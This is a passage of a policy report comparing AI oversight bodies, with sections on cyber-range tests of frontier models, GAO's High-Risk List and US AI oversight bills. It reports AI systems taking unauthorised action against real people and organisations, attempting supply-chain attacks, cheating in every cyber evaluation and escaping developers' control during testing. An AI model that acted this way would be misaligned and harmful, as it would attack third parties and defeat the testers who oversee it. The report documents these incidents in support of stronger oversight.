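
So far the institute has published unwelcome results without losing access. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Six weeks after that report, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. That is encouraging, although a report that could stop a launch would strain the relationship more.

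The UK government says it publishes the institute's findings to be more transparent and improve public understanding. The institute's leadership changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director around the middle of the year, and Henry de Zoete was chief executive by December. Leung has been chief technology officer since May 2024, so the technical work has had more continuity than the top job.

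### The December 2026 hacking tests

The AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

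That range had a weak path for models to find. The institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and did not include a deliberate way in. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, published on 1 December.

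| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the team had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these figures measure what the models can do without them rather than what a customer can make them do. The network also had no security staff watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The results are still a warning for defenders, because someone might steal a model or find a way around its safeguards.

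The test gave the public an outside check on OpenAI's own safety rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI launched it about five days later, but the public did not see the results until nearly two weeks after that. The institute could have asked for more time before the launch but could not have required it.

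Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the strongest models, since any better model will probably also succeed every time. Only speed and cost still do. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote. At the median costs in the table, the 23 successful runs used only about $7,000 worth of model time. The main expense is the months of expert work on each new range, so a centre with very few specialists would soon be testing new models on old ranges.

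In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that raising the limit on how much computing a model may use changes its measured ability. A centre that tested models with too little computing, or without checking what the models did, could publish a badly wrong figure.

### When the institute's own test went wrong

During a routine cyber test in 2026, the British institute's AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, much as in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the institute published an analysis of why the model involved, Mythos 5, had attempted an unapproved supply-chain attack. It also described changes it had made to secure its testing and the work that remained.

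The institute deserves credit for disclosing this, especially since CAISI was publishing nothing at the time. But a government testing centre can cause the same harm as the companies whose models it tests, and more staff and money do not prevent that. Before the institute tests a dangerous model, another government body could check that the test environment is sealed off. The National Cyber Security Centre, which already reviewed the design of Zero Energy, would be an obvious choice.

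### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other parts of the office write guidance, support research and help businesses adopt AI. The office therefore promotes the technology it regulates, as the chief AI officers in US agencies do.

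On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI acting outside human control.

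The office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of the company's yearly sales. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the office can fine a company for refusing to supply information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. A developer based outside the EU has to appoint a representative there.

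Before these powers took effect, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June 2026. The British institute had published its test of Mythos Preview in April. Britain got faster results through voluntary cooperation, having spent more than two years building relationships with developers. Legal powers are most useful when voluntary cooperation fails, and the EU may soon find out how much they help.

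The office can also learn about problems from people other than a company's managers. It has a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model.

The office's main weakness is its size. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes limited resources and competition with private companies for AI specialists. The European Commission is trying to make up for this with outside safety firms and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel can advise on such cases, but the office's own staff have to gather the evidence and defend a decision.

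Politicians and campaigners also disagree about how the office should use its small staff. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against focusing enforcement only on cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted it to avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms.

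The US government could also retaliate against EU enforcement. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, and the companies most likely to face the first AI fines are also American.

### The first investigations and the research exemption

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by 31 July the Commission was discussing the summer's hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

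Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The two companies may have a strong defence. The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

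The dispute seems to be about when a developer's duty to assess and reduce risks begins. If it begins when the company offers a model to customers, the law does not cover a model's escape during testing. If the duty applies continuously to any company that sells powerful models, it also covers how the company contains its next model during testing.

Under the narrower reading, the law would not apply when an escape could do the most damage, because developers often test for dangerous abilities before release and with safeguards off. Under the broader reading, a company that feared a fine for a failed experiment might run fewer risky tests and know less about its own models. The office could reduce that risk by leaving companies free to test whatever they liked in a sealed environment and penalising them for letting a model reach outsiders.

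### The three bodies compared

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Very small, with recent departures | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in AI safety |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and corrections, evaluate models, and fine up to 3 percent of yearly sales |
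| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, often before release | Compulsory if necessary, though the research exemption may limit it |
| Publication | Stopped publishing in 2026 | Regular test results, and a report on its own incident | Announced its first requests without naming the companies |
| Independence | In the Commerce Department, but reporting informally to the White House | Inside a ministry, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister | Inside the Commission, which also promotes AI, with advice from 60 outside experts |
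| Continuity of leadership | Two directors left between April and July 2026, with no permanent one by November | Changed its top leader in 2026 but has had the same chief technology officer since 2024 | A permanent part of the Commission, which appointed a new lead scientific adviser in 2026 |

Of the three testing bodies, only the European Commission's AI Office can punish a developer for refusing it access. The British institute is the only one that regularly publishes how the newest models perform on demanding tests. It could help the AI Office by sharing its methods, and it already publishes some of its testing software for free.

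CAISI's advantage is that it belongs to the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American companies. According to Bertuzzi, that government has already used export controls against a model based on Anthropic's Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. CAISI could not have issued such an order itself, but it can take its test results directly to officials who can. This makes it more influential than one would expect from its budget, provided it has enough specialists to get the results right.

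These strengths might not help with a model that a company never releases. Suppose a developer trained a model that was exceptionally good at hacking and used it only inside the company. CAISI and the British institute could ask to test it, but the developer could refuse. The AI Office could insist only if the Commission's broader reading of the research exemption prevailed.

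## What separates the areas that improved from those that did not

In most areas that left the High-Risk List for good, officials could say in advance what finished work would look like, staff and money lasted until the end, and the problem did not keep changing. The table compares the cases from earlier sections on these three conditions and three others. "One owner" means that one official or agency answers for the whole problem. "Independent measurement" means that someone outside the agency checks its results. For areas that left, the ratings cover the last years before removal. The ratings are judgements about each area's history, not GAO's own.

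| Area | Outcome | Definable end state | One owner | Legal duty to report on a plan | Independent measurement | Lasting staff and money | Stable target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Left in 2001 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Weather satellites | Left in 2019 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense supply chains | Left in 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
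| Security clearances, first listing | Left in 2011, returned in 2018 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Security clearances, second listing | Still listed | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Defense finances | Listed since 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Listed since 1997 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| IT management | Listed since 2015 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
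| Food safety | Listed since 2007 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Toxic chemicals | Listed since 2009 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The Year 2000 work gets a "no" for legal duty because OMB, not Congress, ordered the agencies' quarterly reports. Supply chains would have rated much lower before 2010, when the Defense Department first had numerical goals and a stable team. Toxic chemicals get a "yes" for legal duty because EPA must publish an annual plan of the evaluations it expects to start or finish and the resources they need.

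All four areas that GAO removed from its list had a definable end state and a stable target. Of the six still on the list, only Defense finances have both. Staff and money separate the areas even more clearly. The three areas that left and stayed off had enough staff and money until the work was done, and none of the other seven fully did.

Independent measurement may matter most for whether a removal lasts. Of the four removals, only the 2011 clearance decision lacked such measurement, and that is the only one GAO reversed. Measurement was still weak in November 2023, when the intelligence agencies' inspector general found that several agencies had not accurately recorded how long their clearances took.

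### Why a reporting duty is not enough

The areas that improved were no more likely to have a legal duty to report on a plan. Only one of the four removed cases fully had one, compared with three of the six still listed. In another area, the law requires the White House's drug policy office to publish a national strategy with performance targets, but GAO found that the office missed the legal deadline for its 2024 strategy, missed the later date it had given Congress, and had not set the required two-year and five-year targets.

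The Department of Homeland Security has done better. It must report to GAO every six months on its management problems until GAO takes the area off the list. GAO narrowed the area in 2013 and 2023, and by 2025 the department had met three of the five criteria. But the area has been on the list since 2003, so even a well-designed reporting requirement works slowly.

Defense finances are the clearest exception to the pattern. They have an obvious goal (a clean audit opinion), one department in charge, a law requiring a plan, and outside auditors every year, yet they have been on the list for three decades. The department still has to overhaul its financial systems, assess the skills of its financial contractors, and plan how to replace staff who leave. These conditions seem to make success possible without guaranteeing it when the job is very large.

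A more basic weakness of the table is that anyone rating these cases already knows how they ended, and may see a clear end state wherever officials reached one. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a problem with a clear end is usually easier to fund. A better test would be to give GAO's original descriptions of all 67 areas to people who don't know which ones have left the list, and ask them to rate each area's conditions as they stood when GAO listed it.

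### Testing two conditions on the whole list

GAO's 2025 ratings of 36 areas allow a rougher test of two conditions. GAO marks 17 of the areas as needing work by several entities, and these are the least likely to have one owner. They had met an average of 0.7 of the five removal criteria, compared with 1.6 for the other 19. Areas that need legislation had met about as many criteria as those that do not, with averages of 1.3 and 1.2.

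Responsibility can be clearly assigned even when a problem spans several agencies. GAO listed the sharing of terrorism-related information as high-risk in 2005 because federal, state and local bodies were not sharing it in time. Donald Kettl's *Managing Risk, Improving Results* (2016) describes a 2013 plan that assigned each of 16 priority objectives to one agency and one named official. GAO removed the area from the list in 2017. In 2025 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring interagency groups to write collaboration plans, and naming an official for each task would probably be the most useful part of such a plan.

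The results for staff are more striking. GAO identifies 20 areas where skills gaps, meaning too few people or people without the right skills, contribute to the problem. None of the 19 it rated had met more than one criterion, and the average was 0.5. Of the 16 other rated areas, excluding the one on the federal workforce itself, 11 had met two or more, and the average was 2.1.

Part of this difference is automatic, because capacity is one of the five criteria and an area short of skills will rarely meet it. But if each of the 16 areas had met one fewer criterion, their average would still be 1.3. GAO may also look harder for skills gaps in areas that are doing badly. Even so, the result agrees with the smaller table, where lasting staff and money best distinguished the cases that improved from those that did not.

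### Skills gaps, listed since 2001

The federal workforce has its own high-risk area, "strategic human capital management", which GAO added in 2001. That area has focused on skills gaps since February 2011, according to *Strategic Management of Human Capital*. The problem has shrunk only slightly in recent years. Skills gaps contributed to 22 of 35 high-risk areas in 2021, according to Nextgov's *Human capital woes make high-risk operations worse, GAO says* (2021), and to 22 of 37 in 2023, according to Federal News Network. In 2025 they contributed to 20 of the 37 areas other than human capital.

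Staff shortages can be severe. FEMA had only 9 percent of its disaster-response workforce available for Hurricane Milton in 2024. The Energy Department office that cleans up nuclear waste had 263 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2023, and 44 percent of its staff will be eligible to retire by 2030. GAO links that office's shortages to project failures, delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. Kettl calculated that 0.2 percent of the federal workforce managed Medicare and Medicaid, which accounted for 20 percent of federal spending.

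Lasting improvement takes more than one good year of hiring. The Social Security Administration gained about 3,200 employees in fiscal 2023, then lost about 1,000 in fiscal 2024. Its average time to process a first disability claim rose from 184 days in fiscal 2022 to 231 in fiscal 2024, and pending claims grew from about 941,000 to 1.2 million.

OPM, which is supposed to help other agencies close their skills gaps, has its own gaps in project management, data analytics and other areas. GAO found that OPM did not have a complete plan for closing them, and it still had none as of the 2025 update. In August 2025, OPM had 14 open priority recommendations, some on skills gaps, according to GAO (2025).

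GAO counts about $920 million in savings from the human capital area since 2001. More than $915 million of that came from the Army moving some jobs from soldiers to civilians. GAO also counts more than 200 benefits that it could not express in money, but the area has still not met the criterion for demonstrated progress.

### The workforce cuts of 2025 and 2026

GAO's 2025 ratings predate the second Trump administration's large staff cuts. At a House hearing soon after the ratings came out, Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, called the administration's blanket approach to the cuts "not a best practice", according to Federal News Network's *‘How you do it matters’*. He thought the government should first decide which functions to drop, then deal with the people who performed them.

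Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, objected that GAO's solutions amounted to "basically more government" and did nothing about the two years it takes to fire a bad employee. Dodaro replied that GAO was not asking for a larger government, only for enough people to do what Congress and the administration had decided on.

Cloud has a point, because an agency that cannot replace unsuitable staff may keep its skills gap however many people it employs. But broad cuts do not solve that problem, because they also remove people whose skills the agency needs, and those who can most easily find other jobs may leave first. The administration has already promised to refill some of the jobs lost at CISA. The cuts have also made results harder to measure, for example by ending FDA's new office for tracking the effect of its food safety rules.

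If staff matter as much as the record suggests, the areas whose agencies lost the most people should get lower ratings for capacity in 2027 and for demonstrated progress later. If their ratings hold steady or improve, Cloud's argument will look much stronger. Comparing them with areas whose agencies lost few people would help separate the effect of the cuts from other changes.

### GAO's own explanation

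GAO puts leadership first, and it counts Congress and OMB as leaders along with agency heads. Its 2022 study describes key practices that correspond to GAO's five removal criteria and illustrates them with 12 areas. Five of these had left the list, one had been narrowed and six were first listed in 1990. GAO also interviewed current and former officials about the areas that had left.

GAO chose these areas partly because they had "demonstrated and sustained progress", so the study cannot show whether stalled areas used the same practices. Some stalled areas did have leadership commitment. In 2025 it was the only criterion that cybersecurity, human capital and FDA's oversight of medical products had fully met, after 28, 24 and 16 years on the list.

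The study is also circular. GAO removes an area only after it meets the five criteria, so every removed area will appear to have used the matching practices. Demonstrated progress is the clearest example, because saying that areas improve by making progress explains nothing. In 2025 GAO raised the drug misuse area from "not met" to "partially met" on this criterion, partly because estimated overdose deaths had fallen by 21 percent in two years, but it said agencies still had to find out why deaths were falling.

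GAO intended the study as a guide for managers, and it is more useful for that purpose. It advises agencies to give each action a responsible person, a completion date and milestones. Leadership probably matters, but it is hard to judge fairly because people tend to call leaders committed after they succeed. A named owner and a stable team are easier to check while the work is underway.

### Kettl's causes and remedies

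Kettl identified eight "root causes" in GAO's 2015 report and checked which of them affected each of the 32 areas then on the list. He then drew up eight "root solutions" from GAO's reasons for removing 23 earlier areas. The table shows where each problem ranked on his two lists.

| Problem | Place among causes | Place among remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Working across organisational boundaries | 1 | 6 |
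| Performance measures | 2 | 7 |
| Old information systems | 3 | 1 |
| Action by Congress | 4 | 4 |
| Staff skills | 5 | 5 |
| Financial management | 6 | 2 |
| Contract management | 7 | 3 |
| Complex or new technology | 8 | 8 |

If the remedies matched the causes, the two would rank in a similar order. Kettl acknowledged that they do not, and said this is likely because work across boundaries and performance measures have become more prominent since 1990 and GAO now concentrates on the areas that are hardest to fix.

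His second reason is probably the more important, because the areas on the two lists had different kinds of problems. Those that left often had old computers, poor accounts or weak contracts, which one agency can largely fix by itself. Those that remained more often needed several organisations to work together. His remedies are good evidence of what helped the easier cases, but they may not be enough for harder ones such as food safety.

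The examples for three of his eight remedies are also weaker because those areas returned to GAO's list. He credited a strong performance management system for the removal of security clearances in 2011, but GAO listed them again two years after he wrote. He used the Postal Service to illustrate better staffing, although it had already returned to the list in 2009 for its finances. His example of new technology was the census, which GAO listed again in 2017, though each census is a new operation.

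Kettl's strongest finding is that most areas have several causes of trouble at once. Areas on the 2015 list had an average of 4.8 of the eight causes, and nearly three-quarters had at least five. An agency that fixes only its computers may therefore see little improvement. The counts depend on one person's reading of GAO's reports, so they partly reflect what GAO chose to write about. Kettl attributed the growth of the list more to GAO "shining a brighter light" than to worsening government.

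### Why the conditions are often missing

GAO and Kettl describe what agencies lacked but say less about why Congress and the White House did not provide it. Political scientists offer three explanations that do not depend on bad management.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that legislators have good reasons not to inspect agencies routinely. Routine inspections, which they called "police patrols", take a lot of time and mostly find things that no voter cares about. It takes less effort to set up "fire alarms", rules that let people who are harmed complain, and then take credit for helping them. Fire alarms can also be better oversight, because they direct attention to actual harm.

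Security clearances fit this explanation well. Delays prompt complaints but missed warning signs usually do not, and Congress demanded speed 19 years before officials issued quality measures. The weather satellites fit it badly, because Congress held hearings and paid for the work before forecasters had lost any data. GAO had warned Congress about the possible data gap, which suggests that Congress will act before anyone is harmed if someone else does the monitoring.

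In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, Moe (1989) argued that laws creating agencies are compromises, so an agency's opponents help design it. The opponents press for divided authority, cumbersome procedures and small budgets. The agency's supporters expect to lose power one day, so they write detailed duties and deadlines that later officials cannot easily undo. The resulting agency fits neither side's idea of good management.

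EPA was one of Moe's examples, and its work on toxic chemicals still fits his argument, because Congress gave it more duties in 2016 without increasing its funding to match. Defense finances fit much less well, because no organised group is campaigning for accounts that auditors cannot verify, and Congress has repeatedly demanded a clean audit opinion.

Meyer and Zucker (1989), in *Permanently Failing Organizations*, argued that organisations that perform badly often survive for years because workers, customers and local communities depend on their existence more than on their results. When an organisation starts to fail, these people have more reason to defend it as it is, and they can block changes that would improve it at their expense.

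Congress could not end the Postal Service's losses without disappointing its customers or its employees. Managers may also not mind being on GAO's High-Risk List. Kettl reports that a listing can help officials win attention and money, and that the secretary of veterans affairs asked GAO to put his department on the list in 2015.

The Resolution Trust Corporation does not fit this pattern. Its employees also had jobs to protect, and its cost estimates rose from $50 billion to nearly $90 billion within its first year. But Congress gave it a limited task and a January 1996 deadline to hand over its remaining work, and it closed. A closing date can stop an organisation from outliving its purpose, but it would not suit permanent work such as food inspection.

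## AI oversight proposals tested against the conditions

None of the three main US proposals for overseeing AI developers would guarantee the overseer lasting staff and money, the condition that best separated the high-risk areas that improved from those that did not. The proposals are a House bill called the FRONTIER Act, a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a federal clearinghouse for AI audits that the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed in September 2026.

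### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It grew out of a broader draft they had published seven weeks earlier, which House Democrats' AI commission opposed within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already faced criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

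The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger developers have additional duties on top of those that apply to smaller ones.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
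| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it, and normally report every three months on risks from using models in-house |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which judges at least every six months whether the safety measures are adequate |

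A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The power over internal use would be a real gain, because CAISI and the British institute can only ask to test a model that a company has not released.

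Only the secretary could use the emergency power, and no other official, not even the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. This would prevent conflicting orders, but if the secretary hesitated, nobody else in the executive branch could step in. States could not set their own requirements for developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, and this ban would have no end date. State attorneys general could still sue developers that broke the federal rules.

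The bill provides no money for the new office and no special hiring powers. Its fees would fund only a register of large developers. In 2016, Congress similarly gave EPA more chemicals to review without enough money to review them. The bill also does not mention CAISI, so the Commerce Department could end up with two offices evaluating the same models.

The duty to hire a verifier starts at least a year after the department first licenses one that can take on new work. If understaffed officials took three years to license anyone, the largest developers would go at least four years without this check.

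Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not have a report softened first. But the developer would choose the verifier, which would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct. The standard for adequate safety measures, that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is also vague enough that two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. GAO would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were, but the bill does not require anyone to check how well the under secretary used the verifiers' findings.

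The computing threshold could also become outdated, because the department could raise it but not lower it. If developers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes 5 × 10²⁵, which the law would not cover.

Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in August. Other AI bills had also stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

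If the bill does not pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for AI legislation and will control both chambers, but that the White House may resist. The administration prefers voluntary reviews. It described its review process to a few technology companies before publishing the specifics, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, and a nonprofit group sued to obtain them.

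### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower progress at the frontier. Amodei suggests, for example, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

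Only Amodei's proposal would give overseers a more stable target, because it would slow the technology down. Ninety days would be plenty of time to run existing tests, since the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but not enough to build a new test like the institute's Zero Energy network, which took five months.

The law would also have to specify what happens if the government misses the 90-day deadline. EPA has the same deadline for reviewing new chemicals and has usually missed it. If a developer could go ahead when the government was late, an understaffed regulator would have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a different proposal, which would require CAISI to test models but let companies release them if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers had to keep waiting, they would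 have a strong reason to lobby for more evaluators or weaker tests.

Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could see models that the company never releases. Anthropic has begun working with some, but it can end the arrangement, which is a good reason to require such access by law.

None of the five principles deals with the regulator's own staff or budget. Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, was more specific about the government's role. According to Quartz (2026), it would let the government block dangerous models and would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold) whose developers also met a revenue or spending test.

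### The evaluation clearinghouse

Developers now test their own models or choose the outside firms that do. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit.

Neutral assignment would fix the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, but it would not ensure that auditors did careful work. The government chose its own background-check contractors, yet one of them, USIS, allegedly skipped quality reviews. The clearinghouse would therefore need staff who could repeat a sample of audits.

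The clearinghouse's funding would also be uncertain, because developers could choose whether to pay. If five companies paid equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a fifth. The company most likely to leave might be the one with the worst results. Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory for every developer above the threshold.

The federation wants accredited private auditors partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president could pressure it too. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government might do the assessments faster itself because there are only about five frontier developers.

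The table rates the three proposals on the six conditions.

| Condition | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's plan | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable end state | Partly: the standard has no number | Partly: a waiting period has a clear end, but safe enough does not | Partly: minimum standards for auditors |
| One owner | Mostly: the Commerce Department, but CAISI's role is unclear | No: not among the five principles | Yes, for auditors only |
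| Legal duty to report on a plan | Partly: yearly reports on incidents, but no plan | No: the risk assessments bind companies, not the regulator | No |
| Independent measurement | Partly: the developer chooses the verifier | Partly: outside testers and embedded evaluators | Mostly: neutral assignment |
| Lasting staff and money | No | No | Partly: fees, but voluntary ones |
| Stable target | No | Partly: slows the change | No |

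The proposals would work better together. Congress could require developers to hire verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, have a clearinghouse assign them, and set a waiting period so they have time to do their work. Congress would still have to pay for enough government specialists to check that work.

### Would the rules protect large companies?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the outline got a cold reception outside Anthropic. One objection to rules like these is that big companies can easily afford them, while smaller competitors cannot.

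If an audit costs $5 million a year, three years of audits would take 30 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $50 million in that time, but only 0.3 percent for one that earned $5 billion. The bill's sponsors reply that it exempts small companies from the costly duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying it applies only to a "handful of companies". A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years before it needs an audit, and $15 million is 1.5 percent of that. Few companies that can raise $1 billion would give up over such a cost.

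Startups are less sure that revenue-based exemptions protect them, according to an essay in Lawfare. For example, their customers might demand audits that the law does not require. Congress could find out whether the exemptions work by requiring a yearly count of new companies that reach each tier.

The waiting period could help smaller competitors, because it would mainly delay the company with the strongest model while others caught up. A limit on everyone's pace would protect the leaders more, since it would tend to preserve the current ranking. Large companies could probably gain an advantage more easily by influencing the rules and choosing friendly verifiers, which is a good argument for the clearinghouse.

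### What a hundredfold increase means

In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person, and counts a task as one a model can complete if it succeeds half the time. GAO updates the High-Risk List about every 24 months, enough time for 6.7 doublings, or about a 100-fold increase. Between two updates, the best public models would go from the 27-hour tasks METR says they can complete now to tasks of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work.

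The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were 7.2 months instead, the increase would be tenfold, and AI could still do much more by the time GAO next rated the overseers.

Some oversight work would grow about as fast as the length of the tasks. Evaluators often measure a task's length by timing skilled people on it. Timing one person on each of 50 tasks would take 1,350 hours of work if each task took 27 hours. If each took 2,700 hours, it would take 135,000 hours, or about 65 people working for a year. Evaluators would have to find ways to measure models with less labor, and METR already says that AI abilities are getting harder to measure.

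Other work would hardly grow. Officials can check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours just as quickly whatever the model can do. The number of developers may not change much. A model that can do tasks a hundred times as long is also not necessarily a hundred times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the trend provides little direct evidence about dangers such as biological weapons. One small improvement could enable a model to escape a test environment, while several large ones might add little risk.

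METR's doubling time for the length of task AI can complete is a better guide to how often tests need replacing than to how many inspectors a government needs. At that rate, the length would have grown 2.6-fold during the five months the British institute spent building Zero Energy.

### Does the record apply to AI?

AI oversight could be easier than oversight in other high-risk areas. The FDA is responsible for about 125,000 foreign food facilities, while there are only about five frontier developers. Two verifier reports from each developer would make ten a year. Assigning 20 government specialists to each developer would cost about $30 million a year for all five, at $300,000 a person and not counting computing. That is three times CAISI's current allocation, but less than a third of the EPA's budget for reviewing chemicals.

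AI could also help overseers by reading a developer's test logs, looking for gaps between the company's safety framework and what it does, and writing new tests. These tools will improve along with the models that overseers are checking. But the British institute found that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so officials would need to recheck some of the AI's work by other means.

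The strongest reasons to expect the old problems to recur involve the government rather than AI. AI evaluators who need a Top Secret clearance wait in the same queue as everyone else, which can take five months. Several officials share responsibility for CAISI, which depends on yearly spending bills, and the bill to write it into law would cap its number of technical experts.

The small cost does not guarantee that Congress will pay it, since Congress left EPA's chemical programme short of a smaller sum for years.

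This history is more relevant to AI because the technology changes quickly. A five-month wait for a clearance is a nuisance at an agency whose work changes slowly, but at an AI testing centre, the tests a recruit was hired to run might be out of date before the recruit arrived. Good oversight is affordable because there are few developers, but the usual delays would do more damage than they do in food safety.

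### Should GAO list AI oversight in 2027?

AI oversight would probably qualify for the High-Risk List, because AI could affect public safety, national security and economic growth. GAO can list a problem before it causes a disaster, as it did with the weather satellite gap, which it listed before forecasters lost any data. GAO's new strategic plan already includes evaluating how well AI regulations work, according to Will.

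A listing would bring OMB, GAO and the responsible officials together, and might help them win money from Congress. GAO would also have to decide who was responsible, which would make the divided authority over CAISI harder to ignore.

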